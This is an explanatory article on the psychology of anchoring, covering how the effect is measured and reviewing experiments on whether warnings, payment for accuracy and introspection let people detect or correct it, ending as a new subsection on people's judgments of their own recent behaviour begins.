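# Why anchoring effects persist when people know about them, and how far deliberate correction can go

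## What is anchoring, and how is its size measured?

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a number considered shortly before. People who have just considered a high number tend to guess higher than people who have considered a low one, even when the number has no bearing on the question. Psychologists call the number the anchor and the shift the anchoring effect. They have observed this effect in answers to general-knowledge questions, property valuations and criminal sentences, among other judgments.

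In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that received 10 and 45 percent in the group that received 65, a difference of 20 points, even though participants had no reason to think the wheel carried information about the United Nations. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

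Most later experiments use the same two-question procedure, a comparison with the anchor followed by an estimate, but usually drop the instruction to move up or down from the number. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson describe a typical study in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), in which people say whether the Mississippi River is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles and then estimate its length. The first question ensures that every participant compares the anchor with the quantity being estimated.

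The experimenter still has to choose the anchors, and a number that seems high for one question may be modest for another. To address this, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), first asked the questions of a calibration group that saw no anchors. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. Researchers can also use the calibration group's estimates to put answers to different questions on a common scale. For example, if the typical answer in the high-anchor group falls at the 70th percentile of the unanchored estimates, they can average that result with results from questions about rivers, mountains or populations.

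### Provided, self-generated and incidental anchors

A provided anchor comes from outside the person making the estimate, usually from the experimenter. Examples are the 1,200 miles in the Mississippi question and the number on the wheel.

A self-generated anchor is a starting value that people think of themselves and know to be wrong but close. Simmons and colleagues give the example of someone asked what year George Washington became president. Many people do not know, but they know that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776 and that the presidency came later, so they start at 1776 and work forward. They know which way to adjust, whereas the participant at the wheel of fortune may not know whether the true value is above or below the anchor. Partly for this reason, researchers have argued over whether both kinds of anchor work through the same mechanism, with biased recall and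 insufficient adjustment as the main candidates.

An incidental anchor is a number that is present when someone makes an estimate, but that nobody asks them to compare with it. For example, a shopper adding up the cost of a basket of groceries might pass a garden grill priced at $199.99. If the price tag raised the shopper's estimate of the bill, that would be incidental anchoring. This would be the most alarming kind of anchoring, because everyday life is full of stray numbers, but it also has the weakest evidence.

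### The anchoring index

The gap between two groups' estimates is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart their anchors were. Twenty percentage points is a large gap if the anchors were 30 and 55 and a smaller one if they were 0 and 100. The anchoring index takes account of this by dividing one difference by the other:

anchoring index = (average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

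Suppose one group considers an anchor of 3,500 and gives an average estimate of 3,000, while another considers an anchor of 1,200 and gives an average estimate of 1,500. The average estimates differ by 1,500 and the anchors by 2,300, so the index is 1,500 ÷ 2,300, or about 0.65.

The index would be 1 if everyone repeated the anchor as their estimate. It is 0 when the two groups give the same average answer, as they would if everyone ignored the anchors. Values outside this range are possible. A negative index would mean that the high-anchor group guessed lower on average than the low-anchor group, which could happen if people overcorrected for the anchor.

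In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes how visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, judged whether the tallest redwood was taller or shorter than one of two anchors, 1,200 feet or 180 feet, and then guessed its height. The average guesses were 844 and 282 feet, respectively. The guesses differed by 562 feet and the anchors by 1,020 feet, a ratio of 55 percent, which Kahneman calls typical. He gives 44 percent for the wheel of fortune experiment, but the medians published in 1974 for the question about African countries differ by 20 for anchors 55 apart, a ratio of 36 percent.

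Adding a third group that sees no anchor lets researchers measure the effect of each anchor separately. In another question at the museum, visitors said how much they would pay each year to protect seabirds from oil spills. The average answer was $64 with no anchor, $20 after a question that mentioned $5, and $143 after one that mentioned $400. The overall index is 123 ÷ 395, or about 0.31, but this conceals a large difference between the two anchors. The low anchor moved the average $44 of the $59 between the unanchored average and the anchor, or 0.75 of the way, while the high anchor moved it only $79 of $336, or 0.24.

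The index also depends on how extreme the anchors are. If the museum's visitors had given the same guesses after a high anchor of 12,000 feet, the index would have dropped from 0.55 to about 0.05. Indices from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the anchors were about equally extreme, which is a good reason to set anchors by percentile.

### Why one person's answer cannot show the effect

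Suppose a woman sees the wheel stop at 65 and answers 45 percent. She may have been anchored, or she may have already believed the figure was about 45. Telling which would require knowing what she would have answered if the wheel had stopped at a different number, which nobody can observe. Asking her again with a new anchor does not help much, because she will remember her first answer.

Experimenters get around the problem by comparing groups. If they assign the anchors at random, the two groups should have roughly equal knowledge of the United Nations, so a gap between their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the anchors. The experimenter learns how much the anchors moved the answers on average, but not whose answers moved or how far.

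People cannot tell how much an anchor has changed their own estimate. Kahneman points out that they are aware of the anchor and even pay attention to it, but cannot imagine how they would have thought if it had been different or absent.

Researchers can try to measure an individual's susceptibility to anchoring by giving each participant many questions, some with high anchors and some with low ones, and computing a personal score. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, combined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most such tasks have very low reliability, so someone who looks highly susceptible on one set of questions may well look resistant on the next.

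### How large the effect is on average

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, published in *Management Science*, is the most complete meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) of anchoring so far. Schley and Weingarten (2026) gathered 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. They report an average effect of g = 0.825 (95 percent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884).

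Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people within a group differ from one another. It includes a slight correction for small samples. If answers to a percentage question have a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.825 corresponds to a gap of 16.5 points between the groups' averages. At that g, if answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average person in the high-anchor group guesses higher than about 80 percent of the low-anchor group. Unlike the anchoring index, g does not depend directly on the distance between the anchors.

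That is a large effect for psychology. For comparison, *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* finds an effect of about 0.60 for another well-known bias, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as lives lost.

The results behind this average vary widely, however. Some variation would occur even if every laboratory ran the same experiment, because each would test different people. The statistic I² estimates the share of the variation that this sampling chance doesn't explain. Schley and Weingarten found an I² of 93.73 percent, so chance accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation and real differences between the studies account for the rest. The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average, so a new experiment with its own questions and anchors could easily produce a result well outside it.

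The size of the effect depends partly on the type of anchor. Schley and Weingarten found reduced or null effects for incidental anchors, for anchors from a different dimension than the estimate (such as a weight before a question about length) and for random numbers. Across the whole literature, random numbers seem to have smaller effects than numbers that might be hints, although Kahneman wrote that obviously random anchors can be just as effective as potentially informative ones. The wheel of fortune in the 1974 study shows only that a random number can produce an effect.

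Comparisons between studies are hard to interpret because the studies differ in many ways at once. An experiment avoids this problem. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, less informative anchors produced smaller effects. More extreme anchors produced larger effects, as did cognitive load (a second task that occupies part of a person's attention).

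The effect also looks more modest in economic valuations. In *Anchoring in economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled 53 studies of the prices at which people say they would buy or sell something, and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

Publication bias tends to make the average of published studies too high, because journals accept striking results more readily than null ones. In a common correction called trim-and-fill, statisticians look for a shortage of small studies with weak results and add hypothetical ones to restore the balance. Schley and Weingarten report extensive publication bias in anchoring research, but find that the effect remains large after they account for it. In an earlier version of the paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, they wrote that the corrections made only a small difference.

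This may not be very reassuring, because such corrections have a poor record. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a test by Kvarven and colleagues on 15 psychology topics that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication by many laboratories. The meta-analyses' estimates were on average nearly three times as large as the replications', and three standard corrections, including trim-and-fill, did not meaningfully close the gap. The figure of 0.825 may therefore still be too high. But bias would have to be extraordinarily large to account for all of it, and the experiment with 1,968 participants did not depend on which results journals had published.

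The evidence for incidental anchoring is weaker. A reanalysis of that literature on the psychology blog Replication Index found that the less precise studies had reported larger effects, a common sign of selective publication. After correction, the estimated effect was 0.039 on a correlation scale, with a standard error of 0.058, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the claim that anchoring is large and robust applies to numbers people have compared with the thing they are estimating, not to every number they see.

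### System 1, System 2 and Kahneman's claim

Kahneman explains the persistence of anchoring by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic. It takes little or no effort, and people have no sense of controlling it, as when they read a word on a billboard. System 2 is slow and deliberate and takes attention, for example when someone multiplies 23 by 48 without paper. The names refer to kinds of mental activity, not parts of the brain.

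System 2 makes the final estimate of a redwood's height, but that estimate depends on what comes to mind about redwoods. Kahneman holds that System 1 retrieves these thoughts automatically and involuntarily. An anchor of 1,200 feet makes thoughts of enormous trees easier to retrieve, so careful reasoning starts from a sample of evidence already biased toward the anchor. Kahneman concludes that "System 2 has no control over the effect and no knowledge of it." As support, he describes people who first considered whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 144. The number influenced their estimates of his age at death, though they confidently denied that such a useless number could have done so.

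The claim of "no control" is stronger than the rest of the chapter supports. Kahneman accepts that in some cases, such as the Washington question, people deliberately adjust away from an anchor, which is System 2 at work. The chapter also recommends deliberately thinking of arguments against an anchor as a possible defense, and it ends by advising readers to mobilize System 2 when the stakes are high. That advice would be pointless if System 2 could do nothing. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read "no control" as a statement about retrieval, meaning that people cannot stop the anchor from affecting what comes to mind. They may still be able to correct for it before they commit to an answer.

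Kahneman's sentence also combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first, about detection, is that people cannot tell that an anchor has moved their own estimate, or by how much. Someone can know that anchoring is common and still not know whether it has just affected them. The second, about control, is that people who want to avoid the effect cannot bring their estimate to where it would have been without the anchor.

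People could be able to detect an anchor's effect but not control it, or the reverse. Someone might sense a pull toward 65 but be unable to judge how far to lower their estimate. Someone else might notice nothing and still reduce the effect by habitually listing reasons why any proposed number could be wrong. If people could detect the exact size of the shift, they could easily correct for it by subtracting it.

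To test detection, researchers can ask people how far the anchor moved them and compare the answers with the actual difference between groups. To test control, they can randomly assign some people to resist the anchor and check whether that group has a lower anchoring index than a group given no such instruction. An index of 0.3 with the instruction and 0.5 without it would be evidence of partial control, even if every participant denied having been influenced.

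## Do warnings and rewards for accuracy remove the effect?

Psychologists have tested both warnings and rewards for accuracy, and neither has removed the effect in the standard two-question experiment. It is less clear whether either one reduces it. Rewards should help if people give anchored answers because they don't try hard enough, and warnings should help if people try hard but don't realize that the anchor is a problem.

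In a 1973 technical report, an early version of their famous paper, Tversky and Kahneman compared biased judgments to errors of eyesight. Distant objects usually look blurred, so people use sharpness as a clue to distance. On a clear day, this makes a hilltop look closer than it is. Learning this does not make the hilltop look farther away, but a hiker who knows about the illusion can allow for it before deciding to climb.

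According to Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, people can correct a biased judgment only if they are aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answers to make the correction. A reward provides only the motivation. A warning can tell people that the bias exists and which direction it runs, but usually not its size, so they still have to decide how much to correct.

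A remedy can reduce anchoring without eliminating it, so a report that one "failed" can be ambiguous. It may mean only that people who received the remedy still gave different answers depending on the anchor, or it may mean that the remedy did not reduce the effect at all, leaving them as strongly affected as people who did not receive it.

A small experiment can show that a remedy does not eliminate anchoring, because the effect is large and easy to detect, but it takes far more people to show that a remedy does not reduce the effect. Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a halving of the effect as reliably as the effect itself. The experimenter has to measure the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups both with and without the remedy, then compare the two differences, which doubles the variance of the result. The change is also only half as large as the original effect,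 which requires four times as many people. Each group must therefore be eight times as large, and because there are twice as many groups, the experiment needs sixteen times as many people in total. Many of the experiments on warnings and rewards were much too small to detect a reduction of this size.

### Payment for accuracy

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman reported in a single sentence that paying participants for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. They gave no figures for the paid participants, so readers cannot tell how large a reduction the study might have missed. Later researchers mostly agreed with them. Simmons and colleagues quote a 2002 review by Chapman and Johnson, which concluded that "incentives reduce anchoring very little if at all." The one exception they note, a 1989 study by Wright and Anderson, had only a marginally significant result.

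Wilson and colleagues tested whether a prize for accuracy would reduce anchoring in their fourth study. They asked 58 social psychology students at the University of Virginia to estimate how many physicians the local Yellow Pages listed, a subject all of them had said they knew little about. Some students first received an identification number of about 1,930 on an adhesive note and judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. The others saw no anchor.

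Every student heard that the most accurate answer to one of the questions would win a dinner for two. For some it was the question about physicians, and for the others it was a later question about how many varieties of rice the world grows. This was a sensible design because both groups knew about a prize, but only one had a reason to work harder on the physicians question.

The students who saw the anchor gave much higher estimates (r = 0.45, or about one standard deviation). Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the prize changed the size of this effect. On the physician question, though, students competing for the prize gave higher estimates whether or not they had seen an anchor. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the extra effort may have led these students to decide that their first guesses were too low. If so, the prize made them think harder without protecting them from the anchor.

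However, only 22 people saw an anchor in this study, about 11 for each version of the prize. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference between the two anchoring effects is about one standard deviation, as large as the anchoring effect itself. Even if the prize had halved the effect, the difference would usually have been too small to detect. The reward was also modest, because each student had only a small chance of winning the dinner.

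Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, ran a much stronger test with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Anchoring was one of four kinds of reasoning problem, and each student worked on two. The anchor was about 20 or about 80, depending on the last digit of the student's phone number and the first two digits of their year of birth, so students could see that it was arbitrary. They then judged, for example, whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated how many minutes it takes.

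The experimenters randomly assigned each session a bonus for an answer within 2 of the truth. The bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, slightly more than the median student earned in a month.

Students with the larger bonus spent 24 percent longer on each anchoring question, but the anchor affected them about as much. With the standard bonus, estimates rose by 0.49 for each additional point on the anchor, which is practically the same as the anchoring index because everyone saw an anchor near 20 or near 80. With the larger bonus, the rise per point was 0.017 greater (standard error 0.08), and the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from about −0.14 to +0.17. The experiment therefore rules out a reduction of more than about 30 percent, but not a smaller one. The larger bonus also did not reduce the number of students who repeated the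 anchor as their estimate.

The money did improve performance on a different task, which suggests that the students believed in the bonus and made a useful effort to earn it. In one question from that task, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and students have to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10, but the correct answer is 5. The larger bonus raised the share of correct answers on questions like this by about 10 percentage points. Students can check the tempting wrong answer to these questions with simple arithmetic, but they have no similar way to check whether 60 minutes is a good estimate of how long light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

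Enke and colleagues also asked 68 people, most of them researchers in experimental economics, to predict the results. On average across the tasks, they expected performance to improve by about 25 percent with the standard bonus and by another 25 percent with the larger one. Their predictions for anchoring were among the most overoptimistic.

Enke and colleagues found almost the same anchoring effect when they offered no bonus. This evidence is weaker because every student answered the unpaid questions first, so practice or fatigue could have created or hidden a difference between the unpaid and paid answers.

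### Why the pooled evidence on payment disagrees

Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, seems to contradict these results, since it links incentives with reduced or null anchoring effects. But in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, the preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, incentives had only a small or null influence. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that reported both projects together, acknowledges this conflict, although the two projects' results matched for several other moderators.

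Both results can be correct, because the meta-analysis compares studies that paid participants with studies that did not, and these studies also differ in other ways. Experimental economists usually pay for performance, as Enke and colleagues note, while psychologists often use hypothetical questions. Economists also favor certain tasks, such as asking people to put a price on something. *Anchoring in economics*, the meta-analysis of such prices, found smaller effects for random anchors than for non-random ones, and smaller effects when people were selling.

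An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose 100 psychology studies have an average effect of 0.9, 50 economics studies average 0.5, and payment makes no difference in either field. If 10 of the psychology studies and 40 of the economics studies paid their participants, the average effect would be 0.58 in the paid studies and 0.86 in the unpaid ones. Payment would seem to reduce anchoring by about a third.

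Analysts can adjust only for the differences between studies that they have recorded. A researcher who pays participants may also write clearer instructions or pick questions with well-established answers, and a meta-analysis may not record either. Selective publication can distort the comparison further if journals are more likely to accept a study of incentives when the incentives appear to work.

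Random assignment within one experiment avoids these problems, but the result applies most directly to the payments, questions and people in that experiment. The metastudy tested only anchors given to participants, so it does not show how payment affects people who choose their own starting value. Payment may also help in some settings that the meta-analysis covered and the metastudy did not.

For provided anchors, the randomized evidence still seems the better guide. The metastudy suggests that payment has a small effect at most, and the Nairobi experiment makes it hard to argue that the payments were too low. Similarly, *Anchoring in economics* pooled studies of prices and found no discernible effect of financial incentives.

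### What happens when people receive a warning

Wilson and colleagues tested warnings in their fifth study, with 408 psychology students who again had little knowledge of the subject. The question was the same one about physicians, with no prize. A control group saw no anchor, and a second group saw the anchor without any warning. Seven more groups saw the anchor and also read a warning, which differed in its content or its timing:

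| When the warning came | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Before the anchor | A number in your head can influence your later answers |
| Before the anchor | Large numbers lower later estimates (this was false) |
| Before the anchor | Large numbers raise later estimates |
| Before the anchor | Large numbers raise later estimates, and your identification number might do this |
| After copying the identification number | The same specific warning |
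| After comparing the number with the quantity | The same specific warning |
| After giving an estimate | The same specific warning, with a chance to change the estimate |

The instructions were clear. Participants read an example of the effect, followed by the request "please be careful not to have this contamination effect happen to you."

None of the warnings eliminated the effect. The control group's average estimate was 219 physicians, and every group that saw the anchor gave a significantly higher average. This part of the result is convincing because the seven warnings covered most of what an experimenter could reasonably tell people about the existence and direction of the effect, and all seven groups still averaged well above the control group.

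Wilson and colleagues also found no significant differences among the groups that saw the anchor, with or without a warning. With only about 45 people per group, the experiment was too small to show that warnings do nothing. If the anchor raised estimates by one standard deviation, a warning that removed a third of that effect would have produced no significant difference more often than not.

The warnings do seem to have changed people's answers. The three groups that were told before the comparison that large numbers raise estimates gave average estimates of 487, 539 and 501, while the group that was told the opposite averaged 641. Wilson and colleagues tested this one contrast and found that the difference was narrowly statistically significant.

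The group that received its warning last averaged 745 beforehand. When participants could then revise their estimates, they lowered them significantly, but not by enough to remove the effect. Their first answers averaged 526 above the control group's, which is a rough measure of the anchor's effect on people who have had no warning. The three groups that received a correct and early warning averaged 290 above the control group, which would be a reduction of about 45 percent.

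That figure is weak evidence because it depends on one group of 45 people, and the answers were so skewed that a few very high guesses could shift a group's average considerably. A better baseline is the separate group that saw the anchor but received no warning. None of the warned groups differed significantly from it. The data are compatible with either a useful reduction in the anchoring effect or none.

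### Correction or compliance?

Even if the warnings changed people's answers, they may not have made anyone less biased. Wilson and colleagues worried that participants were only doing what the experimenter seemed to want. Someone who reads that large numbers inflate estimates may take this as a request for a lower answer. The researchers thought this unlikely because the answers were anonymous, and suspected that people were sincerely trying to be accurate. But although anonymity removes the fear of embarrassment, people can also follow a hint because they think the experimenter knows something they don't.

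The effect of the false warning suggests that participants relied on the experimenter to tell them the direction of the bias. The anchor was pulling their estimates up, but the warning said it was pulling them down. If participants had been able to feel the upward pull, they should have ignored the warning, yet their average estimate was higher than those of the groups with correct warnings. Correcting for a downward pull that does not exist makes an upward bias worse. This is a problem for warnings as a remedy, whether the participants were sincere or merely compliant, because the effect of a warning then depends on whether its information is correct.

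The design also leaves open a simpler explanation. People who read that estimates tend to be too high might guess lower on any question, with or without an anchor, and this would look like resistance to a high one. Wilson and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they used only high anchors and did not warn anyone who had not seen an anchor. Warning people who have seen a low anchor would help separate the two explanations. Their estimates should go up if they are correcting for the anchor, and down if the warning simply makes people guess lower.

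It is also unclear whether the warning caused people to revise their answers, because no group had a chance to revise without one. Some participants might have lowered a guess of 745 on second thought anyway.

Kahneman claims that an anchor automatically affects what comes to mind. If people could block this process in advance, a warning before the anchor should have worked better than one after it. Wilson and colleagues found no such advantage. The group given the specific warning before seeing the number averaged 539, and the group given it just after copying the number averaged 501. This fits the view that people can at best correct an estimate after the anchor has influenced it, although a moderate benefit of an early warning could have gone undetected in groups of this size.

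People sometimes correct too much. Wilson and colleagues contrast their results with research on priming, in which one task brings a personality trait to mind before participants judge a stranger in another. Participants who are unaware of any connection between the tasks tend to see the trait in the stranger. In a 1993 study by Strack and colleagues, people who were reminded of the earlier task overcorrected and saw less of the trait. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what people believe about their own minds. People find it plausible that thinking about a trait could affect their impression of someone, so they correct a lot. Hardly anyone believes that an identification number could affect their estimate of the number of physicians in town, so they correct only a little.

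### Warnings about starting values people choose themselves

A warning might help more when people generate the anchor themselves. People asked for the freezing point of vodka often start from the freezing point of water, knowing that vodka's is lower. If they stop adjusting too early, a reminder to adjust further should bring them closer to the right answer.

Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, tested payment for accuracy in one experiment and warnings in another. Both influenced people's answers when they had generated the anchor themselves, but not when the anchor was provided. Epley and Gilovich argued that people move away from their own anchor by deliberate effort, so more effort takes them further. A provided anchor, they argued, instead biases the information people bring to mind, so thinking harder does not help.

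This explanation was attractive because it accounted for the repeated failures with provided anchors and left deliberate thinking in control of at least one kind of anchoring. But Epley and Gilovich tested warnings on only 48 people, recruited in a Boston-area train station. If half of them received the warning, the difference between the groups had to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations to reach significance. An experiment of that size can detect a large effect, but it can also exaggerate a small one or produce a false positive.

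In *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, Smith and Norris repeated the experiment three times, with about 12 times as many people in total as the original. They tested 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents in person, and preregistered the work. Participants answered the original questions with both kinds of anchor. The warning described a real estate agent who starts from the price of the last house she assessed and so misjudges the next one. It then asked participants not to anchor too much on the first information that came to mind, and to adjust their estimates.

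For self-generated anchors, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and decreased it in the third. Across all three, it explained only 0.6 percent of the variation in people's adjustments, which is within the range of chance (p = 0.093). The samples differed more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.001), so the warning may have affected different groups differently, though it is hard to see why the same advice would help some and hinder others. These results are too inconsistent to make the warning a reliable remedy. For provided anchors, the warning had no significant effect, and the three samples did not differ.

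Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. They ran three replications of studies by Epley and Gilovich, with 657 participants in total, and examined warnings, cognitive load and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Anchoring appeared reliably, but they found no evidence that any of the three changed its strength, for either kind of anchor.

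FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page in a catalogue of replication studies, includes a 2021 report by Kroworsch and colleagues, who repeated a related experiment that Epley and Gilovich published in 2006. They concluded that their data were evidence against the idea that warnings affect adjustment from self-generated anchors, which is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of an effect. However, the team overlaps with that of Röseler and colleagues, so this should not count as a third independent failure to find the effect.

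The replications did not retest payment, so that half of the 2005 finding is still open. Whether payment helps may depend on how sure people are about which way to adjust. The original result on warnings now looks like a false positive, or at best an effect too small and unreliable to be useful. Participants who start from the freezing point of water know they have to go lower, so uncertainty about direction cannot easily explain why the warnings failed. They were told to adjust but had no way of knowing how far.

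## Can people tell that an anchor has moved them, and by how much?

To undo an anchor's effect on an estimate, people need to know roughly how far it moved them. The evidence suggests that they usually don't know this. Many notice no effect, and those who suspect one have to guess its size.

*Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, first set out the conditions for correcting a bias. One of these, control over the response, is rarely an obstacle with anchoring because anyone can write down a lower number. By contrast, someone who hears unfair gossip about a stranger may be unable to stop disliking that person.

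People have a harder time recognizing that an anchor has moved their estimate and judging by how much. Even a correct warning doesn't include the size of the effect. It also may not make people fully aware of the effect, because those who accept that anchors affect others still have to conclude that this anchor affected them.

### Why the size is hard to work out

Suppose that an estimate is a weighted average of the anchor and the answer the person would have given without it:

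e = w·a + (1 − w)·u

Here e is the estimate, a is the anchor, u is the unanchored estimate and w is the anchor's weight. A weight of 0 means that the anchor had no influence, and a weight of 1 means that the person simply repeated it. Rearranging the equation gives the unanchored estimate:

u = (e − w·a) ÷ (1 − w)

Suppose a man considers an anchor of 3,500 and then estimates 2,800, and that his estimate is a weighted average of the anchor and the estimate he would have made without it. If the anchor's weight was 0.3, his unanchored estimate would have been (2,800 − 1,050) ÷ 0.7, or 2,500. If the weight was 0.6, it would have been (2,800 − 2,100) ÷ 0.4, or 1,750. He knows the anchor and his estimate but not the weight, so any unanchored estimate between 0 and 2,800 is consistent with what he knows.

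A modest error in the weight can also cause a large error in the correction. He needs to lower his estimate by 300 if the weight was 0.3 and by 1,050 if it was 0.6, so doubling the weight more than triples the correction.

He might take a weight from published experiments. If the equation holds with the same weight for both anchors, the anchoring index equals w, because the two groups' average estimates differ by w times the distance between their anchors. But the index varies widely between questions, and the weight can differ between two anchors for the same question. In the Exploratorium's question about seabirds, for example, the weights were 0.75 for the low anchor and 0.24 for the high one. With those weights, the man would calculate his unanchored estimate as 700 or about 2,580. His own record on earlier questions would not help much either, because tests of individual susceptibility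 to anchoring are so unreliable.

The equation is a simplification. It assumes that he would have had a definite answer without the anchor, but many people form an opinion about a quantity only when someone asks. It also leaves open how the anchor has its effect, and averaging is only one of several explanations psychologists have proposed. A more realistic model would probably make the problem harder, because it would add quantities he can't observe.

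### What people say about their own estimates

People could get around this problem if they could sense how much the anchor had moved them. In their fifth study, on warnings, Wilson and colleagues asked participants to rate how writing down the identification number had influenced their own estimate of the number of physicians, and how it had influenced other people's. Participants used a scale from 1 (decreased it a great deal) to 9 (increased it a great deal), with 5 meaning no effect.

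On average, participants rated the anchor's effect at 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for others. Both ratings are close to "no effect", although most of the groups that saw the anchor gave average estimates more than twice the control group's.

The participants who said the anchor had no effect on them gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 in the control group. They were wrong as a group, though some may have been right individually. Estate agents have similarly denied using a list price that had shifted their valuations.

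People who gave higher estimates tended to report more influence from the anchor (r = 0.26), a relationship that accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in their reports. At face value, this means people had some insight, though it was weak. But as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, people may have seen that their answer was high and inferred that the anchor must have raised it. A participant who would have guessed 800 anyway could make that inference and be wrong. The correlation may therefore overstate how well people could sense the anchor's influence.

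Although the average answer was close to 5, which meant no influence, the published statistics imply that only about 150 of some 360 participants chose exactly 5. For the average to be 5.23, some of the others must have said that the number had lowered their estimates. They were probably wrong about the direction, since the anchor was far above what most people would have guessed, so suspecting an influence is not enough to correct it.

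The warnings changed participants' ratings of other people, and the two groups that received the warning latest gave the highest ratings, at about 6. But participants' ratings of themselves did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants seem to have learned from the warnings a fact about people in general that they did not apply to themselves.

Flat denial was more common in two of the earlier studies, where 79 and 86 percent of the participants who saw an anchor said it had not affected them. Most of them had never compared the number with the quantity they were estimating, and some had only checked whether it was written in red or blue ink. Those who denied an influence still gave higher estimates on average than people who had seen no number or fewer numbers. However, later evidence that such incidental anchors affect estimates is so weak that many of the denials may have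 been correct. The fifth study is a better test because its participants did compare the anchor with the number of physicians.

Trying harder may even make people feel less biased than they are. In the study with the restaurant prize, participants competing on the physicians question rated the anchor's influence on themselves lower than its influence on others (5.18 vs. 5.63). Those competing on a different question rated its influence on themselves higher (5.75 vs. 5.33). The prize did not appear to reduce the anchoring effect itself. Only 22 people gave these ratings, so the evidence is weak.

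### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross first demonstrated it in 2002. They gave people short descriptions of various biases and asked how susceptible they and others were. Depending on the study, the others were the average American, classmates or fellow travelers in an airport. People rated themselves as less susceptible. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies in three preregistered experiments with 969 participants and found the blind spot again.

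Early work on the bias blind spot dealt mostly with social biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. Later researchers added anchoring. In the second experiment of *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), 404 people rated their own susceptibility to anchoring at 3.93 on a 7-point scale and the average respondent's at 4.46, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. A rating of 3.93 is near the midpoint of the scale, so these people were not claiming to be immune. People seem more willing to admit that they are prone to anchoring in general than that it has changed the answer they just gave, although the two kinds of rating come from different studies and scales.

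People who rate their own susceptibility as low could really be harder to anchor. Mandel and colleagues checked this by giving the same participants an anchoring question. Average answers were about 190 in one version and 845 in the other, but the size of a person's blind spot for anchoring did not predict how strongly the anchor affected them. This is only weak evidence that self-assessments are uninformative, because one question is a poor measure of a person's susceptibility.

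Pronin and Matthew Kugler proposed in 2007 that the blind spot comes from introspection. People judge others by how people generally behave, but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for signs of bias. If they notice none, they conclude that they aren't biased. This would fit anchoring well, since someone who thinks hard about redwoods after considering 1,200 feet will remember thinking about redwoods, but won't sense that the number affected which thoughts came to mind. But Mandel and colleagues found only limited support for this explanation. Their participants said they relied more on general behavior than on introspection even when judging themselves, and differences in the use of introspection explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the blind spot.

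Mandel and colleagues prefer a less damning explanation. Participants in these studies read that people show a certain bias before they rate the average person, so a high rating may repeat what the experimenter told them. They are told nothing about themselves in particular. In line with this, ratings of others varied less than ratings of oneself, and 78 percent of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 62 percent for themselves. In the 2002 study, people also generally rated a parent as no more biased than themselves, which would be odd if they were simply blind to their own faults.

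This could explain why the warnings about physicians changed only the ratings of other people, since the warnings described what numbers do to people in general. It is less convincing for the second study by Wilson and colleagues, where participants rated themselves as slightly less influenced than others (5.22 against 5.43) even though nobody had received a warning. The explanation also concerns only the gap between the two ratings and does not explain how people could report almost no influence from an anchor that had shifted their average estimate so much.

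### Judging one's own recent behavior

People might find it easier to notice an anchor's effect when they have better information to compare it with. Most students don't know how many physicians their town has, but they should know something about what they did a minute ago. Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, tested whether anchors can change people's reports of their own recent behavior.

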